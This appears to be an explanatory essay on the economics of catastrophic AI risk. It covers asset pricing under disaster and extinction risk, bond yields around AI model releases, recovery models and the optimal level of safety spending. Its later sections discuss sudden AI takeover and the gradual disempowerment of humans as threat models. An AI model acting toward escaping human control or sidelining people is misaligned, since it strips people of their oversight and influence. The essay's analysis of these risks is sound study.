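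Government debt is less safe than the ideal bond in the formula. Wachter assumes that governments may partly default during disasters, either outright or through inflation, and that bondholders then take a loss equal to the fall in consumption. If this happened in half of all disasters, the rate investors demand would fall by about 0.9 percentage points, instead of 1.85, for each 1 percent of disaster risk.

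The probability of disaster is hard to observe. Researchers have often inferred it from share and option prices and then used it to explain share prices, which is circular. Huang, Jin and Zhou's *Real(istic) Time-Varying Probability of Consumption Disasters* estimates it from consumption alone, using national accounts for 42 countries going back as far as 1833. Their method identifies the world wars and the Great Depression as global disasters, but not the recession of 2007–2009. An estimate by Barro and Gordon Liao from option prices put the disaster probability at 42 percent in 2008. Investors may have been far more frightened than the danger warranted, or option prices may have reflected other risks. Even for disasters that have happened many times, estimates from market prices and historical records can differ widely.

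### Investment when capital may be destroyed

François Gourio (2012) models how a changing probability of disaster affects investment. In his model, a disaster reduces productivity and the capital stock by the same proportion, leaving the economy smaller but otherwise unchanged. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) explains that the return on an extra unit of capital is therefore the same after the disaster as before, so firms have no special reason to invest more or less at that point.

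A higher probability of disaster makes investment less attractive because the capital may be destroyed, but it may also make people want to save more because they could end up poor. In Gourio's model, a higher probability reduces investment only if the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is above 1.

With γ = 3, a 1 percent yearly chance of losing 40 percent is about as bad for people as a certain loss of 0.88 percent. If the elasticity is 2, this risk lowers the weight they put on the following year by 0.44 percent, and they invest less, as they would if they were more impatient. If the elasticity is 1, the weight and investment don't change. With power utility, the elasticity is one third, the weight rises by 1.8 percent, and people invest more. Economists disagree about whether the elasticity is above or below 1, so a rising risk of a survivable disaster could raise or lower investment.

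Extinction is a simpler case because its hazard acts like extra impatience whatever γ is. Saving more can't make anyone better off after everyone is dead. If the return on capital stays the same, a higher hazard of extinction therefore leads people to invest less.

### Growth and extinction in long-term rates

AI might cause either very fast growth or extinction. In the basic formula, both prospects raise the interest rate, because people who expect to be much richer or to die soon have little reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this effect as a way to forecast AI that would either raise world economic growth above 30 percent a year or kill everyone. Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them, while the risk of extinction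 lowers the value of shares.

The risk of extinction multiplies the price of a bond that matures in t years by S(t), which raises its yearly yield by H(t)/t, the cumulative hazard divided by the number of years. The timing of the danger, as well as its size, can therefore be inferred from the yields on bonds of different maturities. Suppose the chance of extinction over 50 years is 10 percent, as in the previous section. If all the hazard falls in the first decade, it adds 1.05 percentage points to the 10-year yield and 0.35 points to the 30-year yield. If the hazard is spread evenly over the 50 years, it adds 0.21 points to both. If it all falls in the last decade, neither yield changes, because both bonds mature before the danger begins.

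A short, severe danger would have a much larger effect. If investors agreed that the chance of extinction in the next five years was 75 percent, the five-year yield would rise by nearly 28 percentage points.

In the January 2023 post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

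Their statistical evidence mostly concerns growth. They compare yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia with the growth that followed, and they use professional forecasts of inflation from 89 countries to build a larger set of real rates. They find that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates, whereas several earlier studies found a weak or negative relationship. The bond data start in 1985 at the earliest, and successive 10- or 20-year periods overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than points on the charts. No country in the data has experienced anything like 30 percent growth. For extinction, the argument depends more on theory and on research into how people save when they expect to die sooner.

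Uncertainty about growth can offset much of the effect of expected growth on interest rates. Wachter and Wachter start from spending on AI infrastructure by five American technology firms, which was $381 billion in 2025 and is forecast to be about $755 billion in 2026. They calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to increase by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the spending planned through 2027. They then allow for further jumps of the same size, with a probability of 50 percent a year for two years and about 4 percent a year after 2030. Expected long-term growth reaches about 7 percent a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because people are so unsure of becoming richer that they keep saving. Most of the effect is instead on the premium on shares, which rises by about 3 percentage points.

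Other models give much higher rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI will replace all human labour and that richer households will control more of the AI workers. Households therefore compete to build up wealth before AI arrives. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the competition. People save more in this model, which would normally lower the rate, but borrowers must compensate lenders for giving up wealth that could have given them control of more AI workers.

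### Bond yields around AI model releases

Instead of interpreting the level of interest rates, researchers can measure how rates change when news about AI arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) study US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. In the July 2026 version, they find that yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

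The 30 release dates are so close together that their effects overlap, especially in 2025, which has 16 of them. Andrews and Farboodi therefore use a regression that adds up the effects of every release near a given day. To test whether the result could be due to chance, they draw 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of releases in each year, and count how often these produce equally large changes. In a separate test, they shift the entire yield series forwards or backwards relative to the releases.

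With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, the random-date test gives a p-value of 0.039 after correcting for the number of bonds tested, and the shifting test gives 0.080. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no connection with yields. With a window of 30 days on each side, the values are 0.132 and 0.150, too high to rule out chance by the usual standards.

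Andrews and Farboodi also separate good news about AI progress from bad. They check whether the expected arrival date of general AI on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier in 17 cases and later in 13. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases (p = 0.007 in the shorter window of the random-date test), but the other 13 had no significant effect.

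No single release accounts for the pattern, although dropping certain groups of two or three can make it statistically insignificant. The fall in longer-term yields remains significant after controlling for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news. But the S&P 500 and the share price of Nvidia, whose chips train many of the models, show little unusual movement over the same windows, which is odd if investors learned something important about AI from the releases. The evidence of a link is fairly strong for the shorter window, but it comes from three years in which many other things were affecting interest rates.

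The direction of the change is harder to explain. Yields fell, but in the basic formula, news that brings powerful AI closer should raise them, whether investors expect growth or extinction. Under Andrews and Farboodi's simple model with γ = 2, the fall would mean that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Extreme outcomes include extinction and a world so rich that nobody values extra money.

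Neither interpretation is easy to accept. The second would mean that the yearly probability of an extreme outcome fell by a total of 2.9 percentage points over 30 releases, so it must have been at least that high when ChatGPT came out. A constant hazard of 2.9 percent a year implies a 58 percent chance of such an outcome within 30 years. It seems unlikely that bond investors believed this in November 2022 and that three years of rapid AI progress led them to abandon that belief.

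Andrews and Farboodi also test whether beliefs about extinction fully explain the movements in bond prices. They compare an ordinary government bond with an inflation-linked one that pays on the same date. Both are worthless if nobody is alive on that date, so a change in the probability of extinction moves their prices in the same proportion and does not change their ratio. For longer maturities, the ratio changed around the releases, so something other than the probability of an extreme outcome must have changed too. The direction of the movement suggests that expected inflation fell.

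Yields can fall for several other reasons even when investors expect faster growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* gives the results of a 2026 model by Caleb Maresca, which reverses the prediction of his earlier one. In the new model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the safe rate falls to near zero and the premium on shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. The safe rate can fall because the people who set the price of safe bonds may not be the ones who gain from AI. If AI makes shareholders richer and workers poorer, people who own few shares may expect to consume less in future, and they will accept a lower return on safe savings even as the economy booms.

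Ricardo Caballero suggests instead that AI makes rich households richer, and that more money goes into bonds because these households save more of any extra wealth. Howard Kung and colleagues propose that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi find little support for this, since the cost of insuring against a US default barely moved around the releases.

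A growing fear of survivable disaster would lower yields too. If investors took a powerful new AI model as a sign that AI might cause a financial crisis or a war, they would buy bonds, as they do in Wachter's model. The same news could also make extinction seem more likely, which would raise yields and partly cancel the fall. Faster growth might also leave yields unchanged if it brought new kinds of goods instead of more of the old ones, because people would then have a reason to save for things they can't yet buy. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. The study is some evidence that bond investors respond to AI news, but it doesn't show whether they have become more or less worried about catastrophe.

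### Nuclear fear and household saving

Household saving is a more direct test of whether people act on a fear of extinction. With γ = 1 and a fixed return on savings, a person should spend a fraction ρ + λ of their lifetime wealth each year. Someone with lifetime wealth of $1 million, counting future earnings, and pure time preference of 2 percent would spend $20,000 a year if there were no danger. A 1 percent annual hazard would raise spending to $30,000. Even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over 75 years, which corresponds to an annual hazard of 0.14 percent, would raise it to $21,400. That change would show up in national saving if most people believed in the danger and acted on it.

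The economist Joel Slemrod looked for this effect during the Cold War. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he compared private saving in the United States with the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists thinks the world is to disaster. Americans saved less when the clock stood closer to midnight. In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), he found that, among rich countries, people saved less where more of the public thought a world war was likely.

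Both results have the sign that the extinction formula predicts, but the evidence is weak. A small group of experts sets the clock and moves it only occasionally, so the American study includes few changes, and inflation, taxes and pensions were changing over the same decades. The international comparison covers a couple of dozen countries at most, which differ in many ways besides their fear of war. Financial insecurity could also explain some of the correlation, if people who feel insecure about money are both more pessimistic about world affairs and less able to save.

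Nuclear war is also an awkward test because people disagree about whether they would survive it. Someone who expected to die immediately had a reason to spend, while someone who expected to live through the aftermath had a reason to save, though perhaps in tinned food or farmland rather than a bank account. Slemrod's results suggest that the first motive was stronger on average, but they can't show how many people had each one.

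Fear of survivable disasters affects what people do with their money. Huang and colleagues cite a 2016 survey of Americans in which 45 percent said concern about economic disasters was a very or extremely important factor in deciding how much to invest in shares. A useful survey about AI would ask people separately how likely they think it is to kill them and to take their job. A worker who fears unemployment should save more, which could offset any drop in saving from the fear of death, so a study that measured only general anxiety about AI might find no effect on saving even if both fears were strong.

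### What prices can reveal about extinction

The prices of many financial contracts contain no information about the probability of extinction. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out by 2040 is worth nothing at any probability, because nobody could collect. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives pays whenever the money would be useful, so it should cost the same as a safe bond that matures on the same date. Comparing the prices of the survival contract and the bond would therefore reveal nothing about the hazard, for the same reason that extinction drops out of Andrews and Farboodi's bond ratio.

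A bond's price can still reflect the risk because the buyer gives up consumption today. If people doubt they will live to be repaid, they lend only at a higher rate. But this changes the market rate only if the people who believe in the danger have enough money.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance of extinction in the next ten years and can borrow $100,000 at a real rate of 2 percent. She would owe about $122,000 at the end, but she sees only a 50 percent chance of being alive to repay it, so her expected repayment is about $61,000. That makes the loan a bargain if she wants to spend more now. But lenders limit how much she can borrow against her income and property, so she can't borrow enough to push the interest rate up to a level that reflects her view. A professional investor who bets that rates will rise profits only if other investors become worried while there is still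 time to enjoy the money. If they stay calm until the end, he makes nothing even though he was right about the danger. If the danger takes longer to arrive than he expected, his clients may leave before the bet pays off.

Interest rates could therefore stay low even if some well-informed people thought the hazard was high. Even if rates did reflect everyone's beliefs, a single yield would combine the hazard of extinction with impatience, expected growth, uncertainty and the fear of survivable disasters, and an observer couldn't separate these without assuming values for most of them.

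A bond yield gives at most a rough upper limit on the extinction hazard that investors expect. Suppose the real yield on a 30-year bond is 2.5 percent. If nothing were holding the yield down and impatience and growth added nothing to it, the hazard could average at most 2.5 percent a year, or a 53 percent chance of extinction over the 30 years. If expected growth of 1.5 percent and a γ of 1 account for part of the yield, the limit falls to 1 percent a year, or 26 percent over the period. Precautionary saving holds the yield down, so allowing for it would raise the limit again by an unknown amount. A low long-term yield is therefore decent evidence that investors as a group don't expect near-certain extinction within a few years, but they could still see a 10 percent chance of it over several decades.

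## What changes when there is no recovery

The disasters that economists study usually end in at least a partial recovery. Gourio (2007), in *Disasters and Recoveries*, examined 57 disasters from the twentieth century in which output fell by more than 15 percent. Output fell by an average of 29.8 percent, then grew by 11.1 percent in the first year after the low point. After five years, it was only 6.1 percent below its previous peak. In the 27 largest disasters, output fell by an average of 41.5 percent and was 13.4 percent below its previous peak five years after the low point. These figures slightly overstate the recovery, because output would normally have grown in the meantime.

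In *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2010) used more than a century of consumption data from 24 countries. They estimate that in an average disaster, consumption falls by about 30 percent over about six years, then recovers roughly half of that loss. When they assume instead that each disaster is permanent and strikes all at once, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares becomes ten times as large.

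Recovery doesn't always make shares safer, though. In Gourio's model, the extra return on shares is 3.3 percent if there is no chance of recovery. If recovery is certain, the extra return depends on how willing people are to shift consumption between years. It falls to 0.3 percent if they are very willing, because dividends soon bounce back. It rises to 7.6 percent if they are very unwilling, because everyone expects to be richer soon and wants to borrow, so interest rates rise sharply and share prices drop when investors most need money. The interest rates in this last case are far higher than any on record, which counts against the high figure, although people in real disasters may not have expected to recover.

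Suppose γ is 2, pure time preference is 1 percent a year, and consumption would stay constant without a disaster. The table gives the wellbeing, or utility, lost in each disaster, measured in years of present consumption, with each unit of consumption valued at what it is worth to people today.

| Fall in consumption | Utility lost |
|---|---|
| 30%, with full recovery after 10 years | 4 |
| 30%, half of it reversed after 6 years | 19 |
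| 30%, permanent | 43 |
| 90%, permanent | 900 |
| 99%, permanent | 9,900 |

A permanent fall of 30 percent is about ten times as bad as one that lasts a decade. The table leaves out extinction because this utility function does not cover the case where nobody exists. The function also treats severe poverty as extraordinarily bad, and economists have argued at length about whether that is reasonable.

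### The dismal theorem

When γ is above 1, utility in the standard function falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that this can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. He asked how much consumption people should give up today for one guaranteed unit in about two centuries. Ignoring impatience, the answer is the average of c^(−γ) over all possible levels of future consumption, where c is future consumption relative to today's.

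If the logarithm of c follows a normal distribution and we know its spread, the average is finite. In practice, we have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for this uncertainty turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails, meaning that the probability of an extreme outcome falls slowly as the outcome gets worse.

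Suppose that doubling the size of a fall in consumption, measured on the logarithmic scale, makes it one-sixteenth as likely. A fall to 1 percent of present consumption is twice as large on this scale as a fall to 10 percent, so it is one-sixteenth as likely. But with γ = 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much at the lower level. The next doubling takes consumption down to 0.01 percent, which is again one-sixteenth as likely, but an extra unit there is worth 10,000 times as much as at 1 percent. The worst outcomes therefore make the average value of an extra unit infinite, and people should give up any amount today for one guaranteed unit later. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. More data makes the tail thinner, but the average remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

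Weitzman's main example was climate change. He combined 22 studies of climate sensitivity with an allowance for further feedbacks, and got a 5 percent chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and they look too high now that the UN's climate panel has narrowed its range for climate sensitivity. The theorem holds without them, because it requires only a danger whose worst effects nobody can rule out from experience. AI fits that description at least as well as climate change does.

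Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as people approach starvation. The theorem is also useless as advice, because engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI could all have fat tails, and a society can't give up everything to prevent each of them. Trying to do so would cause the poverty it wanted to avoid.

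A second reply is that utility has a lower limit, because a person can lose only so much. This makes the total loss finite but doesn't refute the theorem. With γ = 0.5, utility never falls below a fixed level, but marginal utility still grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The price Weitzman calculated is therefore still infinite, although any reserve of real size would have a finite value.

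The third reply, which Weitzman himself adopted, uses the value of a statistical life as a cap. He assumed that people die if consumption falls below some floor, and he inferred the floor from the value of a statistical life. With γ = 2 and a value of 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 1 percent of present consumption. He also considered a value of 1,000 times yearly consumption, because a whole civilisation may be worth more than the individuals in it, and that lowers the floor to 0.1 percent.

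A floor on consumption removes the theorem's infinity, but the result depends heavily on where the floor is set. An extra unit of consumption is worth about 10,000 times as much at the 1 percent floor as it is today, and about a million times as much at the 0.1 percent floor. A 1-in-10,000 chance of ending up at the floor therefore adds 1 unit to the price of a guaranteed future unit in the first case and 100 units in the second. Weitzman replied to his critics that any cap would leave a very large number that depends on a parameter nobody understands. He later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" behind his approach than to the particulars (Weitzman 2011). He was right that analysts can't cut off the tail and ignore it, but his argument gives them no way to choose the cap.

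His calculation also doesn't work for extinction. He values a unit of consumption below the floor as highly as a unit at the floor, even though everyone below the floor is dead. Because a guaranteed unit is worth nothing to the dead, the risk of extinction raises interest rates instead of lowering them.

### Choosing the zero point

Adding the same constant to utility at every level of consumption doesn't affect choices between outcomes that everyone survives, but it does affect choices that involve extinction. If extinction has a utility of zero, the constant determines how far above zero the utility of an ordinary life is.

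With γ = 2, we can write utility as

$$u(c) = v + 1 - \frac{1}{c},$$

where c is consumption relative to today's and v is the value of a year of life at today's consumption, measured in years of consumption. Life is then no better than non-existence when c is 1/(1 + v). The table uses the same assumptions as before, with pure time preference of 1 percent and no growth.

| Value of a year of life (v) | Consumption at which life has zero value | Utility lost in extinction | Chance of a permanent 40% fall that is as bad as a 1% chance of extinction |
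|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of today's | 100 | 1.5% |
| 2.5 | 29% | 250 | 3.75% |
| 5 | 17% | 500 | 7.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 10,000 | none (even a certain fall is less bad) |

The loss from extinction differs by a factor of 100 between the first and last rows, although people in all four rows would make the same choices about saving and insurance.

The value of a statistical life seems to determine which row applies. If people value their lives at 100 times yearly consumption and have 40 years left, each remaining year is worth 2.5 years of consumption, as in the second row. Weitzman's 1 percent floor corresponds to the last row because his model treats the rest of a person's life as a single period.

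But in the second row, the loss is 250 from extinction and 900 from a permanent 90 percent fall in consumption, so a planner using this function would rather everyone died than lived in that kind of poverty. Few people would accept this. If we set c = 1 at the average American's consumption, the function gives life zero value at 29 percent of that level, and most people in the world consume less than that but don't generally think they would be better off never having existed.

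The last row avoids this problem by putting the zero point near starvation, but it implies that people value their lives at 4,000 times yearly consumption, far more than their spending to avoid risks implies. No single version of this function matches both what rich people pay for safety and what poor people think of their lives. Letting γ fall at low levels of consumption would fix this mismatch, but there is little evidence on how far it should fall.

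The assumed quality of life after a catastrophe can matter as much as the hazard itself. In *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014) model an economy in which greenhouse gases raise the yearly chance of an irreversible collapse. They first assume that life after the collapse is as good as consuming $1,000 per person a year, about 85 percent below the starting level. They then try $500, which changes the best policy only slightly, and $10, which they suggest could represent extinction. With their utility function, the change to $10 makes the loss from a collapse about 180 times as large at the starting level of consumption, and it affects policy about as much as multiplying the pollution-related part of the hazard by 100.

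The size of the loss also depends on whose lives count. If 8 billion people each have 40 years left, extinction takes away 320 billion years of life. That is the whole loss if preventing a person from being born harms nobody. But if good future lives are worth creating, and humanity would otherwise have continued at that size for 10,000 years, the loss is 80 trillion years, or 250 times as much. The value of a statistical life can't settle which figure to use because it measures only what existing people will pay to go on living.

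### Everyone dying together

Suppose one policy is certain to kill one of an island's 100 inhabitants, and another has a 1 percent chance of killing all of them. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, so if we ignore future generations, the usual method of adding up utilities treats the two policies as equally bad. Many people think the second is worse, and decision theorists call this preference catastrophe avoidance.

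Bommier and colleagues apply the same idea to how long a society survives. In the usual model without pure time preference, the planner is indifferent between a society that lasts exactly 100 years and one that has an even chance of ending now or lasting 200 years.

Their alternative makes each additional year of good life count for less if the society has already had many. If the society ends at date T, its utility is

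$$U = \frac{1 - \exp\left(-\varepsilon\int_0^T u(c(t))\,dt\right)}{\varepsilon},$$

where ε measures aversion to risk over the total. Suppose each year adds 0.01 to the quantity in the exponent, ε times the integral. The certain 100 years are then worth 0.63/ε and the gamble is worth 0.43/ε. The planner would accept a chance of immediate collapse in return for possibly lasting 200 years only if that chance was below 27 percent.

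An impatient planner who adds up discounted utilities would also turn down the even gamble, because the second century counts for less than the first. In an economy with constant consumption and a constant hazard, impatience and this form of risk aversion produce the same interest rate, so economists can't tell from interest rates whether people are impatient or risk-averse in this way.

The two models differ in how much consumption people should give up for safety. If the hazard λ is constant, a planner in the usual model values a small reduction in it as though only 1/(ρ + λ) years were at stake. In the alternative model, the whole expected future of 1/λ years counts. If ρ is 1.5 percent and the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, that is 1,000 years instead of 62.5, so the planner should give up 16 times as much as in the usual model. If the hazard is 1 percent a year, the ratio is only 2.5.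 Aversion to early extinction therefore makes the most difference when the hazard is low. It would matter less to someone who expects the hazard from AI to stay high, because then there isn't much expected future to protect in either model.

In simulations of climate policy, switching to the alternative model has about the same effect as raising the hazard from pollution 100-fold. With the low hazard, the best policy under the usual model is almost the same as in an economy that ignores the danger, while under the alternative, greenhouse gases never reach double their pre-industrial level. But this comparison uses a pure time preference of 1.5 percent in the usual model. When Bommier and colleagues lower it to 0.1 percent, the rate that Stern used for extinction, and recalibrate the alternative to match, the two models lead to nearly the same policies. Much of the usual model's apparent neglect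 of catastrophe therefore comes from its high rate of time preference, and people who already reject pure time preference have less reason to change models.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey argues for a principle close to the opposite of catastrophe avoidance, because a planner may dislike inequality between people once the outcome is known. On the island, the first policy leaves one person dead and 99 alive, while under the second everyone shares the same fate. This argument has some force for small groups but seems weak for extinction. People who want to prevent extinction usually care about the centuries of life that would otherwise follow, and making everyone's fate equal would not replace those centuries.

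### A damaged society that may not recover

In the models so far, a disaster either allows recovery or rules it out. A real disaster could leave a society badly damaged, with a good chance of rebuilding and a smaller chance of never doing so. A model can represent this with three states (healthy, damaged and permanently lost) and a yearly rate for each kind of change between them.

Suppose a damaged society recovers at 5 percent a year and is lost at 1 percent a year. It leaves the damaged state at a combined rate of 6 percent, after about 17 years on average. The chance that it leaves by being lost is

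$$\frac{0.01}{0.05 + 0.01} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

One damaged society in six therefore never recovers. If wellbeing is half its usual level during the damage, a society loses the equivalent of about 8 good years over 17 years. If it could otherwise expect 1,000 good years after recovering, a one-in-six chance of losing them is an expected loss of about 167 good years. Nearly all the expected harm comes from the chance of no recovery, even though recovery is by far the most likely result.

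Now suppose that disasters strike a healthy society at a rate of 0.6 percent a year. If x is the probability that the society is healthy and y the probability that it is damaged, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -0.006x + 0.05y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 0.006x - 0.06y.$$

If the society has not yet been lost, its hazard of permanent loss is 0.01y/(x + y). This is zero at first because the society has to be damaged before it can be lost. After a decade the hazard is about 0.04 percent a year, and it eventually levels off at 0.09 percent. Over a century, the chance of at least one disaster is 45 percent, but the chance of permanent loss is only 7.5 percent. An analyst who treated every disaster as final would put the chance of permanent loss at 45 percent, and one who assumed that societies always recover would put it at zero.

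Preventing disasters is only one way to lower the 7.5 percent. If stored food, spare equipment or preserved knowledge doubled the recovery rate to 10 percent, the share of damaged societies that are lost would fall from one in six to one in eleven. Halving the rate of loss to 0.5 percent instead would lower the share equally, but a society would stay damaged for about twice as long as it would with the faster recovery.

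The 5 and 1 percent rates are illustrative, and there is little historical evidence for the 1 percent rate. None of Gourio's 57 disasters ended in permanent loss. If they were a fair sample, the chance of permanent loss per disaster would probably be below about 5 percent. But countries that disappear are less likely to leave the records needed for such a sample. The countries in the sample could also trade with or borrow from others that were in better shape. After a worldwide disaster caused by AI, there would be no one outside to help, and the AI systems might obstruct the recovery.

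*The Economics of p(doom)* counts both human extinction and permanent disempowerment as doom, but the losses can differ greatly. If disempowered people's lives were 60 percent as good as they would have been otherwise, a 10 percent chance of disempowerment would be as bad as a 4 percent chance of extinction. If their lives were worse than non-existence, disempowerment would be worse than extinction. A single probability of doom combines the two outcomes, so it isn't enough to calculate the expected loss.

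### Catastrophes without a date

A hazard rate suits a sudden AI takeover better than a gradual loss of control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, people lose the bargaining power that came with them. They might keep the right to vote but have little influence through it. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, and each step could look sensible to the people who take it.

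The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative one builds up through many smaller harms, including manipulation, insecure infrastructure and the loss of trust in institutions. These harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have absorbed.

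Both accounts argue for a mechanism without measuring its probability. Critics can reply that people would notice their influence slipping and take it back, or that the human owners of AI systems would keep control even if everyone else lost it. Even if the second reply is right, everyone else would still have lost control. The first is stronger, but competition could put any firm or country that acts alone at a disadvantage. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes this pressure, in which firms hand decisions to AI to cut costs and those that keep slower human decision-makers lose business. However, its formal model begins at a single moment of AI takeover, after which an extinction hazard may apply.

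Treating a gradual process as a single event does little harm if the process is short compared with the period the decision covers. If control passes to AI over three years, a government planning a forty-year tidal barrier can treat the change this way. If the process takes fifty years, a constant hazard rate can be badly misleading, and other models work better.

One option is to model the loss of control in stages. Suppose human influence declines in three irreversible steps, each of which happens at a rate of 5 percent a year once the previous one is complete. The average time until people lose control is 60 years. A constant hazard with the same average would give a 28 percent chance of loss in the first 20 years, but the model with stages gives only 8 percent. Its hazard starts at zero, reaches 1 percent a year after 20 years and is about 2.6 percent after 60. In this model, society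 might already have taken one or two of the three steps during twenty years without a loss of control, so people would need to watch for the steps themselves rather than take those years as reassurance.

Kasirzadeh's account fits a model in which the hazard depends on accumulated damage, much as it depends on accumulated greenhouse gases in Bommier and colleagues' work. Suppose serious shocks arrive at a rate of 5 percent a year, and the chance that a shock causes an unrecoverable collapse rises steadily from 1 to 20 percent over 30 years as institutions weaken. The hazard then rises from 0.05 to 1 percent a year, and the probability of collapse over the 30 years is about 15 percent. Most of the cause of such a collapse would be the earlier weakening of institutions, so investigators who looked only at the final shock would blame the wrong thing.

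The loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe may involve no sudden event. A model could then treat human influence as a quantity that declines over time and include it in the utility function alongside consumption. People could grow richer while losing influence, and a model that measured only consumption would show an improvement. If influence fell by 3 percent a year, half of it would be gone after 23 years and 80 percent after 54. Two forecasters who agreed about everything that was going to happen would therefore date the catastrophe three decades apart if one defined loss of control as losing half of human influence and the other as losing 80 percent.

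The three-state model can include a point of no return by letting the recovery rate fall as people lose the skills, institutions and bargaining power they would need to regain control. If the rate drops from 5 percent a year to 0.5 percent while the rate of permanent loss stays at 1 percent, the chance that a damaged society is eventually lost rises from one in six to two in three.

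## How much to spend on safety and how much risk to accept

If people cannot recover from a catastrophe, they can protect themselves only by spending money before it happens. How much they should spend depends on how large the danger is, how much they value their lives, and how much the spending reduces the risk.

Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) begins by comparing the danger from AI with Covid-19. Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly by staying away from each other. Many AI researchers think the danger from AI is at least that large, which suggests that similar spending could be worthwhile. Jones gives the comparison little weight because nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount.

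Jones's second argument uses the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, people could pay 5 to 10 percent of their income each year to remove it. Real spending would remove only some of the danger, so he builds a model that accounts for this.

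### The spending rule

People have income y, spend x on safety and consume the rest, c = y − x. At the end of the period they face a single risk of extinction, p(x), which falls as they spend more. If they survive, they enjoy future utility V, which they discount by a factor β. They choose x to maximise

$$u(y-x) + [1-p(x)]\,\beta V.$$

At the best x, the last dollar does as much good in safety as in consumption, so u′(c) = −p′(x)βV. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives

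$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \underbrace{\frac{-x\,p'(x)}{p(x)}}_{\text{effectiveness}} \times \underbrace{p(x)}_{\text{risk}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\beta V}{u'(c)\,c}}_{\text{value of life}},$$

where s is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is a multiple of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 times the average American's yearly $56,000. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

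For his main results, Jones assumes that safety spending has diminishing returns. In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent, the danger arrives in ten years, γ is 2, and spending can remove at most half of the risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The table gives the share of GDP he would spend each year until the danger arrives.

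| Case | Jones's best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as a second population of today's size | 29.5% |

Jones also runs 10 million simulations, with the risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent and a wide range of values for the other assumptions. On average, the best share of GDP to spend on safety is 8.1 percent. In a third of the simulations the best share is zero, because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. In 65 percent, it is at least 1 percent.

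These shares appear to be much too high because of a units error. In the baseline, Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk is worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 158 percent of a year's GDP and removes two thirds of that risk, so people would pay about four times what the reduction is worth. The model measures income over the whole ten-year period but expresses the value of life as a multiple of one year's consumption, which makes life look ten times as valuable relative to the spending. His $100,000 calculation avoids this by spreading the sum over 10 to 20 years, but Jones repeated the model's results in slides from August 2025.

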